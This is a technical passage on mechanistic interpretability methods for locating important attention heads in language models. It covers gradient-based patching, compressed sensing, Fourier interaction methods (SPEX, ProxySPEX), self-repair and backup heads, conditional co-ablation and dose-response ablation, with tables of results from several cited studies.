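### Which version to use

The table gives the approximate cost for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Cost in forward passes |
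|---|---|
| Attribution patching, EAP or RelP | 4 |
| Attribution patching with recomputed attention | Under 6 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 16 |
| AtP*, including GradDrop | Under 30 |
| Exact test of all heads | 146 |
| Exact test of all connections | 32,493 |

Testing all 144 heads exactly takes only about five times as much compute as AtP*, so an exact sweep is usually the better choice in a model this small. AtP* saves much more compute for connections, neurons and bigger models.

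For a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP*. Over many pairs, they recommend attribution patching with recomputed attention for attention sites and plain attribution patching for neurons. They didn't test RelP, which appeared more than a year later.

The repairs may matter little for connections between heads and MLP layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared several methods on five benchmark tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. It measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1 and averaged this distance across circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. EAP and RelP both scored 0.08, EAP-IG scored 0.10, and random selection scored 0.74. But EAP did much worse than EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, so the best method seems to depend on the model and the task.

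In their paper on the CircuitKIT toolkit, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend EAP-IG as the default. They have tested their versions of EAP and EAP-IG on four families of models, but their versions of RelP and GradDrop only on name-picking in GPT-2. EAP-IG is therefore a sensible first choice for connections, and RelP looks most promising for neurons. Running two methods and verifying the top sites from both lists takes little compute and protects against errors that only one method makes.

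### When gradients don't help

The output measure has to change smoothly as a site's value changes. Accuracy doesn't, because a small change usually leaves the model's first choice the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same problem arises if the measure is whether a long generated answer passes a test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used only measures based on the next word and left free-form text to future research. A researcher can often substitute a smooth measure such as the logit difference, but the method then ranks sites by their estimated effect on the substitute.

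The software also has to support a backward pass, which needs more memory than a forward pass because it uses stored intermediate values. This method can't be used on living tissue, which has no backward pass.

Estimates are least reliable for large changes. Nanda found them decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything the model has computed so far at that position. RelP reduces the error, but there are usually few enough sites this large to patch each one exactly.

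None of the repairs helps find backups such as the backup name movers, because gradient methods estimate the effect of changing a single site, and for backups the actual effect is small.

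## Testing many sites at once

Gradient estimates don't help when the output measure doesn't change smoothly, such as the share of math problems a model solves. An exact sweep still works, but each test requires the model to generate solutions to a whole set of problems. When only a few sites matter, a researcher can avoid most of these tests by intervening on many sites at once and working out from the combined results which sites were responsible.

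### Blocks and repeated splitting

In the simplest joint test, the researcher randomly assigns the sites to blocks of equal size, patches each block as a whole, and then tests sites one by one in the blocks with the largest effects. If five of 1,024 heads matter and each is in a different block, the number of tests depends on the block size.

| Heads per block | Block tests | Single tests in five blocks | Total |
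|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 20 | 276 |
| 16 | 64 | 80 | 144 |
| 64 | 16 | 320 | 336 |

Kramár and colleagues also tried a hierarchical version, which doesn't depend on choosing one good block size. The researcher starts with a few large blocks, splits the one with the largest effect, tests its parts, and continues with whichever unsplit block now has the largest effect. This tends to find the strongest sites first, so the researcher can stop at any time. If the researcher always splits blocks in half, finding all five heads takes at most 84 tests.

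These counts assume that every block with an important head shows a noticeable effect. Two heads with opposite effects can cancel each other out if they are in the same block, just as they can in the same layer. If the blocks are random, the researcher can reshuffle them, which will probably separate the two heads. A bigger drawback is that the researcher has to repeat the block tests on every prompt pair.

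### Scores from random subsets

Another approach is to draw a new random subset for every test, including each site with some probability p. Each site then gets a score:

score = average effect of the subsets that contain the site − average effect of the subsets that don't

For example, suppose patching head A lowers the logit difference by 0.9, patching B lowers it by 0.3, and patching C does nothing. Four tests give these results:

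| Heads patched | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A and B | −1.2 |
| A and C | −0.9 |
| B and C | −0.3 |

The tests with A average −1.05 and those without it average −0.15, so A scores −0.9. The tests with and without C both average −0.6, so C scores 0. The researcher never tested any head by itself, but all three scores are exactly right.

Every test contributes to every site's score, so the number of tests doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of sites. The scores are exact here only because the four subsets are balanced. With random subsets, the other sites add noise. If five heads have equal effects, the typical error in a head's score after 100 tests is about a fifth of one head's effect. That error is small for any one head, but among a thousand irrelevant heads, the highest scorer could still score about 70% as high as a head that has an effect.

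Each test can also use a different prompt pair, so the scores average over the dataset without extra computation. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend random subsets for many prompt pairs, and blocks for a single pair because block results are easier to interpret. Both methods are mainly useful when gradients are unreliable and exact patching takes too long, such as when patching every layer at every token of a long prompt. Random subsets can also put a statistical bound on the effects of sites that a screen has missed.

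### When effects don't add up

Blocks and random subsets both rely on additivity, the assumption that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. Kramár and colleagues worked out what happens to the random-subset score when pairs of sites interact:

expected score = effect of the site alone + p × (sum of its interactions with all other sites)

The second term is the bias. When a researcher patches one site alone, it has no other patched sites to interact with. In a random subset, each other site is also patched with probability p, so the score includes a fraction p of every interaction.

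Suppose removing either of two heads alone leaves the logit difference at 3, but removing both lowers it to 0. Their interaction is then −3. If p is 0.5, each head scores −1.5, and if p is 0.02, each scores only −0.06. These scores are biased estimates of each head's effect alone, which is 0, but the bias helps a researcher find backups like these that single-head tests would miss.

Effects can also overlap. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) and found that removing six heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects. It seems likely that the heads contribute to the same step, so removing one or two already causes most of the effect. The paper instead suggests that the heads compensate for one another, but they can't do that once all six are gone. Testing random subsets with a small p can still rank such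 heads correctly, because at p = 0.02 a subset that contains one of the six contains another only about 10% of the time. But adding up their scores would badly overestimate the effect of removing all six.

### How many tests it takes

There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose 5 heads out of 1,024. A test with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of candidates, and 9.3 trillion is slightly more than 2^43. Identifying the five heads therefore takes about 43 bits of information, or at least 44 yes-or-no tests.

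A sweep uses 1,024 tests because most of them reveal very little. The researcher already expects almost every head not to matter, so testing one head provides only about 0.04 bits on average. A joint test is more informative if its result is harder to predict. A graded result can provide more than one bit. Accuracy on 100 problems has 101 possible values, so it can provide up to 6.7 bits, and seven tests could be enough in theory. In practice, most results are close together and partly due to chance.

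*Compressed sensing*, a technique from signal processing, comes fairly close to this limit when effects are additive. It reconstructs a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of combined measurements. If k of N numbers are not zero, the number of measurements it needs is roughly proportional to

k × log(N / k)

For 5 heads out of 1,024, the formula gives 38 with logarithms to base 2. Doubling the number of heads to 2,048 increases this result by 5, whereas a sweep would need 1,024 more tests. The formula omits a constant factor that depends on the noise and the choice of subsets, so it describes how the number of tests grows but doesn't give the exact number.

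### Compressed sensing for attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used this technique to find heads that a model needs for a particular skill. One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and solves 78.5% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They searched for the five heads whose removal would lower this percentage most.

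1. Make a table with 100 rows, one for each test, and 1,024 columns, one for each head. A 1 means that the test removes the head by setting its output to zero, and a 0 means that the head stays. About 2% of the entries are 1, so each test removes about 20 heads.
2. Balance the columns so that every head is missing from about the same number of tests, here two.
3. For each row, remove the marked heads, let the model solve 100 GSM8K problems, and record its accuracy.
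4. Estimate each head's effect from the 100 results with a *Lasso* regression.
5. Remove the five heads with the most negative estimates together, and measure accuracy on the full dataset.

Balancing matters because each head appears in so few tests that filling in the table purely at random would leave about 136 of the 1,024 heads untested.

The regression gives each head a coefficient, which estimates the change in accuracy when that head is removed. It chooses the baseline and the coefficients that minimize

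(1 / 2M) × sum over tests of (measured accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute values

M is the number of tests, and the predicted accuracy is the baseline plus the coefficients of the heads removed in that test. With 1,024 coefficients and only 100 results, infinitely many sets of values fit the data perfectly. The last term penalizes large values and sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Bair and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.01.

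Suppose head X is missing from tests 1 and 2, head Y is missing from tests 1 and 3, and accuracy drops by 30 points in tests 1 and 2 but not in test 3. The average drop in the tests without Y is 15 points, so Y looks important if the researcher only compares averages. X alone accounts for all three results, so the regression gives Y a coefficient near zero. But the regression can't separate the effects of two heads that are missing from exactly the same tests. If every head is missing from two random tests, an important head has about a 19% chance of being missing from the same two tests as some other head.

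Each test has to remove only a small proportion of the heads because a few heads are essential for almost everything. Removing either L1H29 (head 29 in layer 1) or L1H31 lowers GSM8K accuracy by 77 points. Bair and colleagues call such heads *universal* and leave them out of their results. A test that removes one of them reveals little about the other heads. Removing 2% of the heads per test spoils about 4 tests in 100 this way, while removing half would spoil about 75.

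### What 100 tests found

Bair and colleagues compared their method with two searches that were more exhaustive. The first removed each head in turn and took the five with the largest effects. The second, a greedy search, removed the head whose loss did the most damage, tested the remaining heads again without it, and repeated this until it had five heads.

| Method | Evaluations | Drop in GSM8K accuracy (points) | Drop on general tasks (points) |
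|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| Single sweep | 1,024 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| Compressed sensing, unbalanced | 200 | 39.5 | 1.9 |
| Compressed sensing, balanced | 100 | 48.4 | 1.1 |

With balanced tests, the method did as much damage as the sweep while using a tenth as many evaluations. Performance on general tasks dropped only slightly, which shows that the method had not simply broken the model. For comparison, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

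The 48.4 comes from one good run. The average over three runs was 40.6, with a standard deviation of 6.8. With 300 tests, still less than a third of the sweep's evaluations, the average rose to 52.4.

The count of 100 also leaves out the tests needed to choose the settings. For each task, Bair and colleagues tried different numbers of tests and proportions of heads to remove, then kept the combination whose heads did the most damage when removed. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 tests at proportions of 1%, 2% and 5%. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the sweep, so the method saves work only if researchers find good settings early, for example by reusing those from a similar model. For GSM8K, the best settings across six models were always 100 or 200 tests at 1% to 5%, so a reasonable guess may be enough.

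### Different heads, similar damage

The method chooses heads less reliably than the drop in accuracy suggests. Over three runs with 100 tests, it found on average a third of the sweep's top five heads. With 300 tests, it found 53%.

The accuracy loss can still match because it comes mostly from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13. Removing just these two lowers accuracy by 35 points. The run with the 48.4-point loss included both. Its other three heads added about 13 points to the loss, as did the sweep's other three, although the two groups had only one head in common.

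Weak heads are hard to rank on 100 problems, where one more wrong answer changes accuracy by one percentage point. Even greedy search, with 5,120 evaluations, agreed with the sweep on only three of the five heads. The method is therefore good enough to disable a skill, but not to list every head behind it. The heads it finds also can't do the task by themselves, since the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept a task's heads and removed most of the others.

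Independent evidence suggests that the two strong heads are the right ones. According to Bair and colleagues, earlier research on arithmetic in the same model found that L16H21 mostly attends to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second.

Their effects are not additive, however. L15H13 alone accounts for a loss of 28.1 points, and the sweep ranked L16H21 even higher. If their effects were additive, the joint loss would be at least 56 points, but it is 35. This hardly affects the search, because additivity has to hold only within the subsets that the researcher tests, and two heads that are each missing from two of the 100 tests have only about a 4% chance of being missing from the same test.

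Sparsity, the assumption that only a few heads matter, is harder to do without. On biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, removing the five heads the method selected in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score by only 0.5 points. No other method found a small set of heads whose removal did much damage either. Either the knowledge is spread over many heads or it is mostly in the MLP layers, which these tests did not alter.

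### SPEX: finding interactions as well

Compressed sensing for heads treats interactions as noise. Measuring them requires a description of the network's behavior with a term for each group of sites. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used a Fourier representation for this in *SPEX*, which they developed for parts of a prompt. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" seem negative separately but are positive together. The same mathematics applies to interactions between heads.

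The representation gives every group T of sites a number F(T). To predict the output after removing a set S, the researcher adds up these numbers, changing the sign of F(T) if S contains an odd number of T's members:

output(S) = sum over all groups T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of sites in both S and T)

In the earlier example, either of two heads alone keeps the logit difference at 3. F is 2.25 for the empty group, 0.75 for each head and −0.75 for the pair. With neither head removed, the total is 2.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.75 = 3. Removing one head flips the signs of its own term and the pair's term, which gives 2.25 − 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3. Removing both flips the signs of the two single terms but not the pair's, which gives 2.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The pair's term would be zero if the heads' effects were additive.

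There is one term for every subset of sites, so 1,024 heads have 2^1,024 terms. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that those involve small groups, usually of no more than five sites. This still leaves more than 9 trillion candidates. The method finds the large terms without checking each candidate:

1. Choose eight random groups of sites. Each of the 256 ways to combine them defines one test, which removes the sites that are in an odd number of the chosen groups.
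2. Run all 256 tests and convert the results into 256 totals. Each total is the sum of many Fourier terms, but because large terms are rare, many totals contain only one.
3. Repeat the 256 tests with a fixed set of sites switched each time, so that removed sites stay in and the others come out. A total with one large term changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of that term's sites. After enough repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the sites.
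4. Do the same with two other choices of eight groups. Subtract the terms already found from all the totals, which may leave only one large term in some totals that had several, and continue until no more terms appear.

Switching one site at a time would take 1,024 repeats. SPEX reduces this to about 50 by choosing which sets of sites to switch with an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message after some of its bits have been garbled. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, 1,024 sites would take about 38,000 tests, which is far fewer than the 9 trillion groups but 37 times as many as a single sweep.

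### ProxySPEX: building on smaller groups

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of tests about tenfold by also assuming hierarchy, which means that if a group has a large term, most of its subgroups do too. They checked this on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and matching images with captions. When they removed one member from each group with one of the largest terms, the remaining group also had one of the largest terms in more than 80% of cases.

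ProxySPEX removes random subsets of sites, giving each site a 50% chance of removal, and records the outputs. It then fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the results. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree might split first on whether head A is missing and then, only if it is, on whether head B is missing, which captures an interaction between the two. An exact formula converts the trees into Fourier terms, and the researcher keeps the largest ones. In the sentiment and caption tasks, about 200 terms were enough.

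The trees have trouble with an interaction if its members have no effect separately, because nothing indicates which site to split on first. ProxySPEX did poorly in simulations where only groups of exactly five sites had any effect. Backup pairs are easier to detect. Removing either head from an intact network does nothing, but the other head is missing from half of the random tests, so each head has an average effect of −1.5, the same as its random-subset score for p = 0.5.

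### Pruning heads with ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues tested the method on the practical problem of removing a share of a model's heads with as little harm as possible. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 231 multiple-choice questions about US history, 120 for the search and 111 for the final test. They searched three groups of three layers separately, so each search covered 96 heads. For each search, they tested 5,000 random subsets, which took about two and a half hours on one data-center GPU.

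They fitted both ProxySPEX and a Lasso without interactions to the results, and used each to choose the heads to keep. A third option was to take the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. The poster by Butler and colleagues gives ProxySPEX's lead in test accuracy:

| Layers | Half the heads kept | Two-thirds kept | Five-sixths kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| 14–16 | 6% | 1% | 5% |
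| 30–32 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

ProxySPEX was ahead in all nine comparisons, but with only 111 test questions, a 1% lead is a single question. Only the larger leads are convincing by themselves. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the pruned models did better than the intact one.

The fitted terms also show how close the heads' effects are to additive. Butler and colleagues squared the terms and calculated what shares of the total came from single heads and from interactions.

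| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Additivity is therefore a fair approximation in the early layers but a poor one in the last three, at least when half the heads are removed. The shares for single heads would probably be higher if each test removed only 2% of the heads, because fewer interacting heads would be removed together.

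### Is it worth fitting interactions?

Bair and colleagues later compared their method with ProxySPEX on the search for math heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They again removed the five heads each method ranked highest.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Drop in GSM8K accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 |

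In this comparison, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues had used for the same number of heads, but its search was much easier because Bair and colleagues limited it to layers 14 to 16, which contain both of the strong math heads. Chance also affects the results. The run with 300 tests did 11 points less damage than the average of the earlier runs with 300 tests.

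Still, compressed sensing did about as well with fewer evaluations and more than ten times as many heads to search. In their other experiments, Butler and colleagues ran 2 to 8 times n × log₂ n tests for n sites. For all 1,024 heads, that would be about 20,000 to 82,000 evaluations, at least 20 times as many as a single sweep. A researcher who wants to find a few strong heads has little reason to run that many. Interactions matter more when the goal is to remove half the heads in a layer, because the result depends on how the remaining heads work together.

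## Finding sites that matter only in combination

A regression on interactions takes thousands of tests because any group of sites could interact, so two checks that need fewer tests are worth running first. Patching each site in both directions shows roughly how much its effect depends on the rest of the network. Removing a known set of sites and then retesting all the others can reveal backups that compensate for the removed sites.

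### What single tests miss

Suppose sites A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output combines them in one of three ways.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising A (putting its corrupted value into the clean run) moves the network from the top row to the row below it. Denoising A (putting its clean value into the corrupted run) moves it from the bottom row to the row above. With AND, only noising changes the output; with OR, only denoising does; and with addition, both do.

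Noising and denoising can also both miss a site when it is tested alone. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if D and E are both 1. Noising A doesn't change the output because D and E are still 1, and denoising A doesn't change it because B is still 0. The same is true of the other three sites, so no single-site test finds any part of this circuit, although noising A and D together changes the output to 0.

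Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections by comparing a noising circuit search with a denoising one that keeps about the same number of connections. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and additive if both do. On the name-picking task in GPT-2 small, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role in the published circuit, while the AND connections typically came from heads with different roles. This fits the idea that OR connections link interchangeable parts and AND connections link successive or complementary steps.

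The labels depend on the cutoff, since a weak additive connection gets the wrong label if it makes one list but narrowly misses the other. The share of each type also varied a lot with the search method, so it shouldn't be taken as a property of the network.

### How common self-repair is

Backups are the best-known example of an OR structure. After Wang and colleagues found them in the name-picking circuit, two studies looked elsewhere for the same behavior, which they called *self-repair*.

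In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual statements. They compared every layer's direct contribution to the answer before and after. In their main example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more and some late MLP layers suppress the answer less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the reason for the redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in this study at about 70% of what was lost.

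Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, and tested several model families on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed it, even some in the last layer, which have no other component after them. The cause there is the final normalization step, which divides the vector by its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this. A few neurons cause another part of it, because they normally erase some of what the head writes and stop doing so once the head is gone.

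The amount of repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, so a researcher can't correct single-site scores by assuming the network always restores a fixed share of that contribution.

### The interaction inside a single patching effect

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two directions of patching differ. For one site, they need the output of four runs:

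- *clean*: the clean prompt, undisturbed
- *noised*: the clean prompt, with the site's corrupted value
- *denoised*: the corrupted prompt, with the site's clean value
- *corrupted*: the corrupted prompt, undisturbed

From these they calculate

pure effect = denoised − corrupted

interaction = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

noising effect = clean − noised = pure effect + interaction

The interaction is the change from restoring the site and everything else together, minus the changes from restoring each separately. In the truth table, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for addition. It is also 0 for each site in the circuit with two AND pairs, so a site with an interaction of 0 may still act in combination with others.

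The interaction vanishes if the site has the same value on both prompts, or if nothing that bypasses the site changes. It also vanishes if the later layers simply add the two changes, as they would if they were linear over the range in question. Otherwise it depends on how curved the later computation is:

interaction = (change in the site) × (average curvature) × (change in everything that bypasses it)

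Suppose a later layer adds the site's value to the rest and squares the sum. If both values go from 0 to 1, the four outputs are 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 2. If both changes are halved, so that the values go from 0 to 0.5, the outputs are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the interaction is 0.5, a quarter of what it was.

The two directions should therefore agree best when the prompts are nearly alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads of GPT-2 small by noising effect and by pure effect, and compared the rankings.

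| Task | What differs between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Name-picking | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Number above the start year | The start year's last two digits | 0.513 |
| Name-picking | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger models, the agreement sometimes almost disappeared, falling to 0.15 for name-picking with three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

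Nearly identical prompts also hide sites, so using them doesn't solve the problem. When the two names were swapped, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but one ranked second when three unrelated names were used instead.

### Which heads each direction misses

The individual scores for three unrelated names show how large the disagreement can be. Ranks among the 144 heads are in brackets.

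| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |

L9H9 restores more of the answer than any other head, but noising it lowers performance only slightly because the interaction cancels most of the effect. For L9H6, the interaction is large enough to reverse the sign of the noising effect, so a researcher who only noises would conclude that this name mover hurts the task.

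Denoising misses most of the heads that pass information to the name movers. Restoring an induction head's output brings back only a signal about the repeated name, and the corrupted sentence has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 there.

Neither ranking is the correct one. "Pure" means only that the rest of the network stayed in its corrupted state.

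Benchmarks can make interactions between sites seem like less of a problem than they are. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction at any site in 99 of 129 such models. A method that works well on these models may still fail on a trained one.

### Interactions within a set

When a researcher noises several sites together, interactions also arise among the sites themselves:

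joint effect = sum of the single noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions of all subsets with at least two members

For a pair of sites, the cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects. On the year task, for example, mean-ablating MLP 1 in GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 0.216, so each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated.

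Cross-interactions have the opposite signs to interactions between a single site and the rest of the network, because they measure the effects of removing sites instead of restoring them. Redundant sites have a positive cross-interaction, since losing both does more damage than the sum of losing each alone. Sites that need each other have a negative one, since once one is gone, removing the other does little further damage. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it.

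A set of 26 heads has about 67 million cross-interactions, too many to measure separately, but their total is easy to measure and can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the values of heads in GPT-2 small with those from prompts with three other names. Replacing the 26 heads of the name-picking circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the 26 heads lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

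The other 118 heads explain the difference. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 without it, so they help in the first case and must have been pushing toward the wrong name in the second. The damage from removing a set of heads therefore doesn't measure that set's share of the behavior.

The cross-interactions also show that "backup" covers several kinds of head. L10H2 has a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the three name movers are removed. L11H2 goes from −0.36 to 0.24, so it hurts the task when the name movers are present and helps when they are removed. But three of the four backups that behave most like name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Their negative interaction with the network as a whole had suggested that they were backups for the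 name movers, but the group test doesn't support this.

### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who already knows some of the important sites doesn't need to test every pair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues remove the known sites and look for others whose effect has grown. Their measurements on the name-picking task show why the removal is needed. They removed heads by setting them to zero. With all heads intact, the logit difference on their sentences was 2.57.

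| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks additive when tested by itself. The redundancy appears only when both groups are gone.

The method works as follows:

1. Choose a *primary set*, here the three name movers.
2. Remove each other head from the intact model and measure the size of its effect.
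3. Remove the whole primary set and keep it removed.
4. Remove each other head again, and measure its effect relative to the model without the primary set.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown from step 2 to step 4.

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. The researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer to use this measure. With 141 candidates, the method takes 284 forward passes per prompt, so the 96 prompts in the main experiment would take about four and a half minutes at a hundred passes a second.

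Gong and colleagues also prove that scoring each site separately in the intact model can't find every backup. Let P be 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is gone. Let b be a backup and n an irrelevant site, both with the value 1 unless removed, and let

output = P + (1 − P) × b

In the intact model P is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. Removing b has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, which isn't in the formula, so any score based on a site's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must rate b and n the same. Once the primary set is removed, the output equals b. Removing b then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

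The growth in a candidate site's effect equals the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one member of the primary set. This includes interactions among three or more sites, which a search over pairs would miss.

### How well it finds backups

Gong and colleagues checked whether the ranking puts the eight documented backups near the top. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

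| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient estimate (GradDrop) | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The method in the fourth row, taking the difference between gradient estimates computed before and after removing the name movers, works almost as well as exact tests. In a large model it would take far less computation.

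An observational measure did nearly as well on this task, reaching 0.93. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly their output size correlates with that of the name movers in the intact model. But when they removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from each ranking, the result for conditional co-ablation was closer to the effect of removing the documented backups.

A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have many false positives near the top. The top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 included about six.

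Any damage of this size might activate the same heads. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost performance, change in the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

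They also tested whether the top eight heads compensate. After removing the name movers, they held these eight heads at their values from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. This reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

The evidence from other models is much weaker. No other model has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used the four strongest induction heads in each of eight models as the primary set. They removed these along with the ten heads that each method ranked highest, then measured the damage on repeated random text. Conditional co-ablation did more damage than random choices in all eight models, on average 6.7 times as much. But attribution patching in the intact model averaged 6.6 times and the GradDrop version 6.9, so conditioning on the primary set brought no clear advantage on this test. Greater damage also doesn't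 show that a method has found backups, because removing heads that were important all along can cause it too.

### When nobody knows the primary set

The method's main limit is that the primary set must already be known. The set can be incomplete, since the ROC-AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers, but it must contain few unrelated heads. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Starting from the induction heads instead gave 0.36.

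Denoising may find some backups without a primary set. The proof covers only scores from the intact model. In a corrupted run, the primary sites also carry the wrong values, so a backup that already writes the right name on the clean prompt can restore the answer. The ranks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues published imply a ROC-AUC of about 0.86 for the same eight backups when sorted by pure effect, and about 0.67 by noising effect. The comparison is rough because the prompts and interventions differ from those of Gong and colleagues, but it suggests that much of the failure to detect backups comes from testing in only one direction.

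### A switch or a counterweight?

The word "backup" suggests a part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, argue that the response was there all along. Instead of just removing an important upstream site, they set it to a range of values, or *doses*. A dose of 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later site contributes at each dose and fitted a straight line:

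contribution = own part + slope × dose

A site with a negative slope is a *counterweight*. Suppose its own part is 0.3 and its slope is −0.3. It contributes 0 in the normal run, 0.3 at dose 0 and 0.6 at dose −1. An experimenter who compares only the normal run with dose 0 could mistake the counterweight for a dormant site that has switched on.

Most of the evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later sites, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. In the name-picking circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

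An experiment by Gong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They weakened the name movers in four equal steps, and the average effect of removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost exactly equal, as we would expect if the effect grew linearly rather than switching on at some point.

This explains backups better than the switch does, at least for the cases tested so far, but it hardly changes how to search for them. A line that happens to cross zero at the normal dose is just as invisible in the intact model, so the researcher still has to disturb the upstream site to see the slope. It does suggest that weakening the primary set may be enough to find its backups, which would keep the network closer to its normal state than removing the set.

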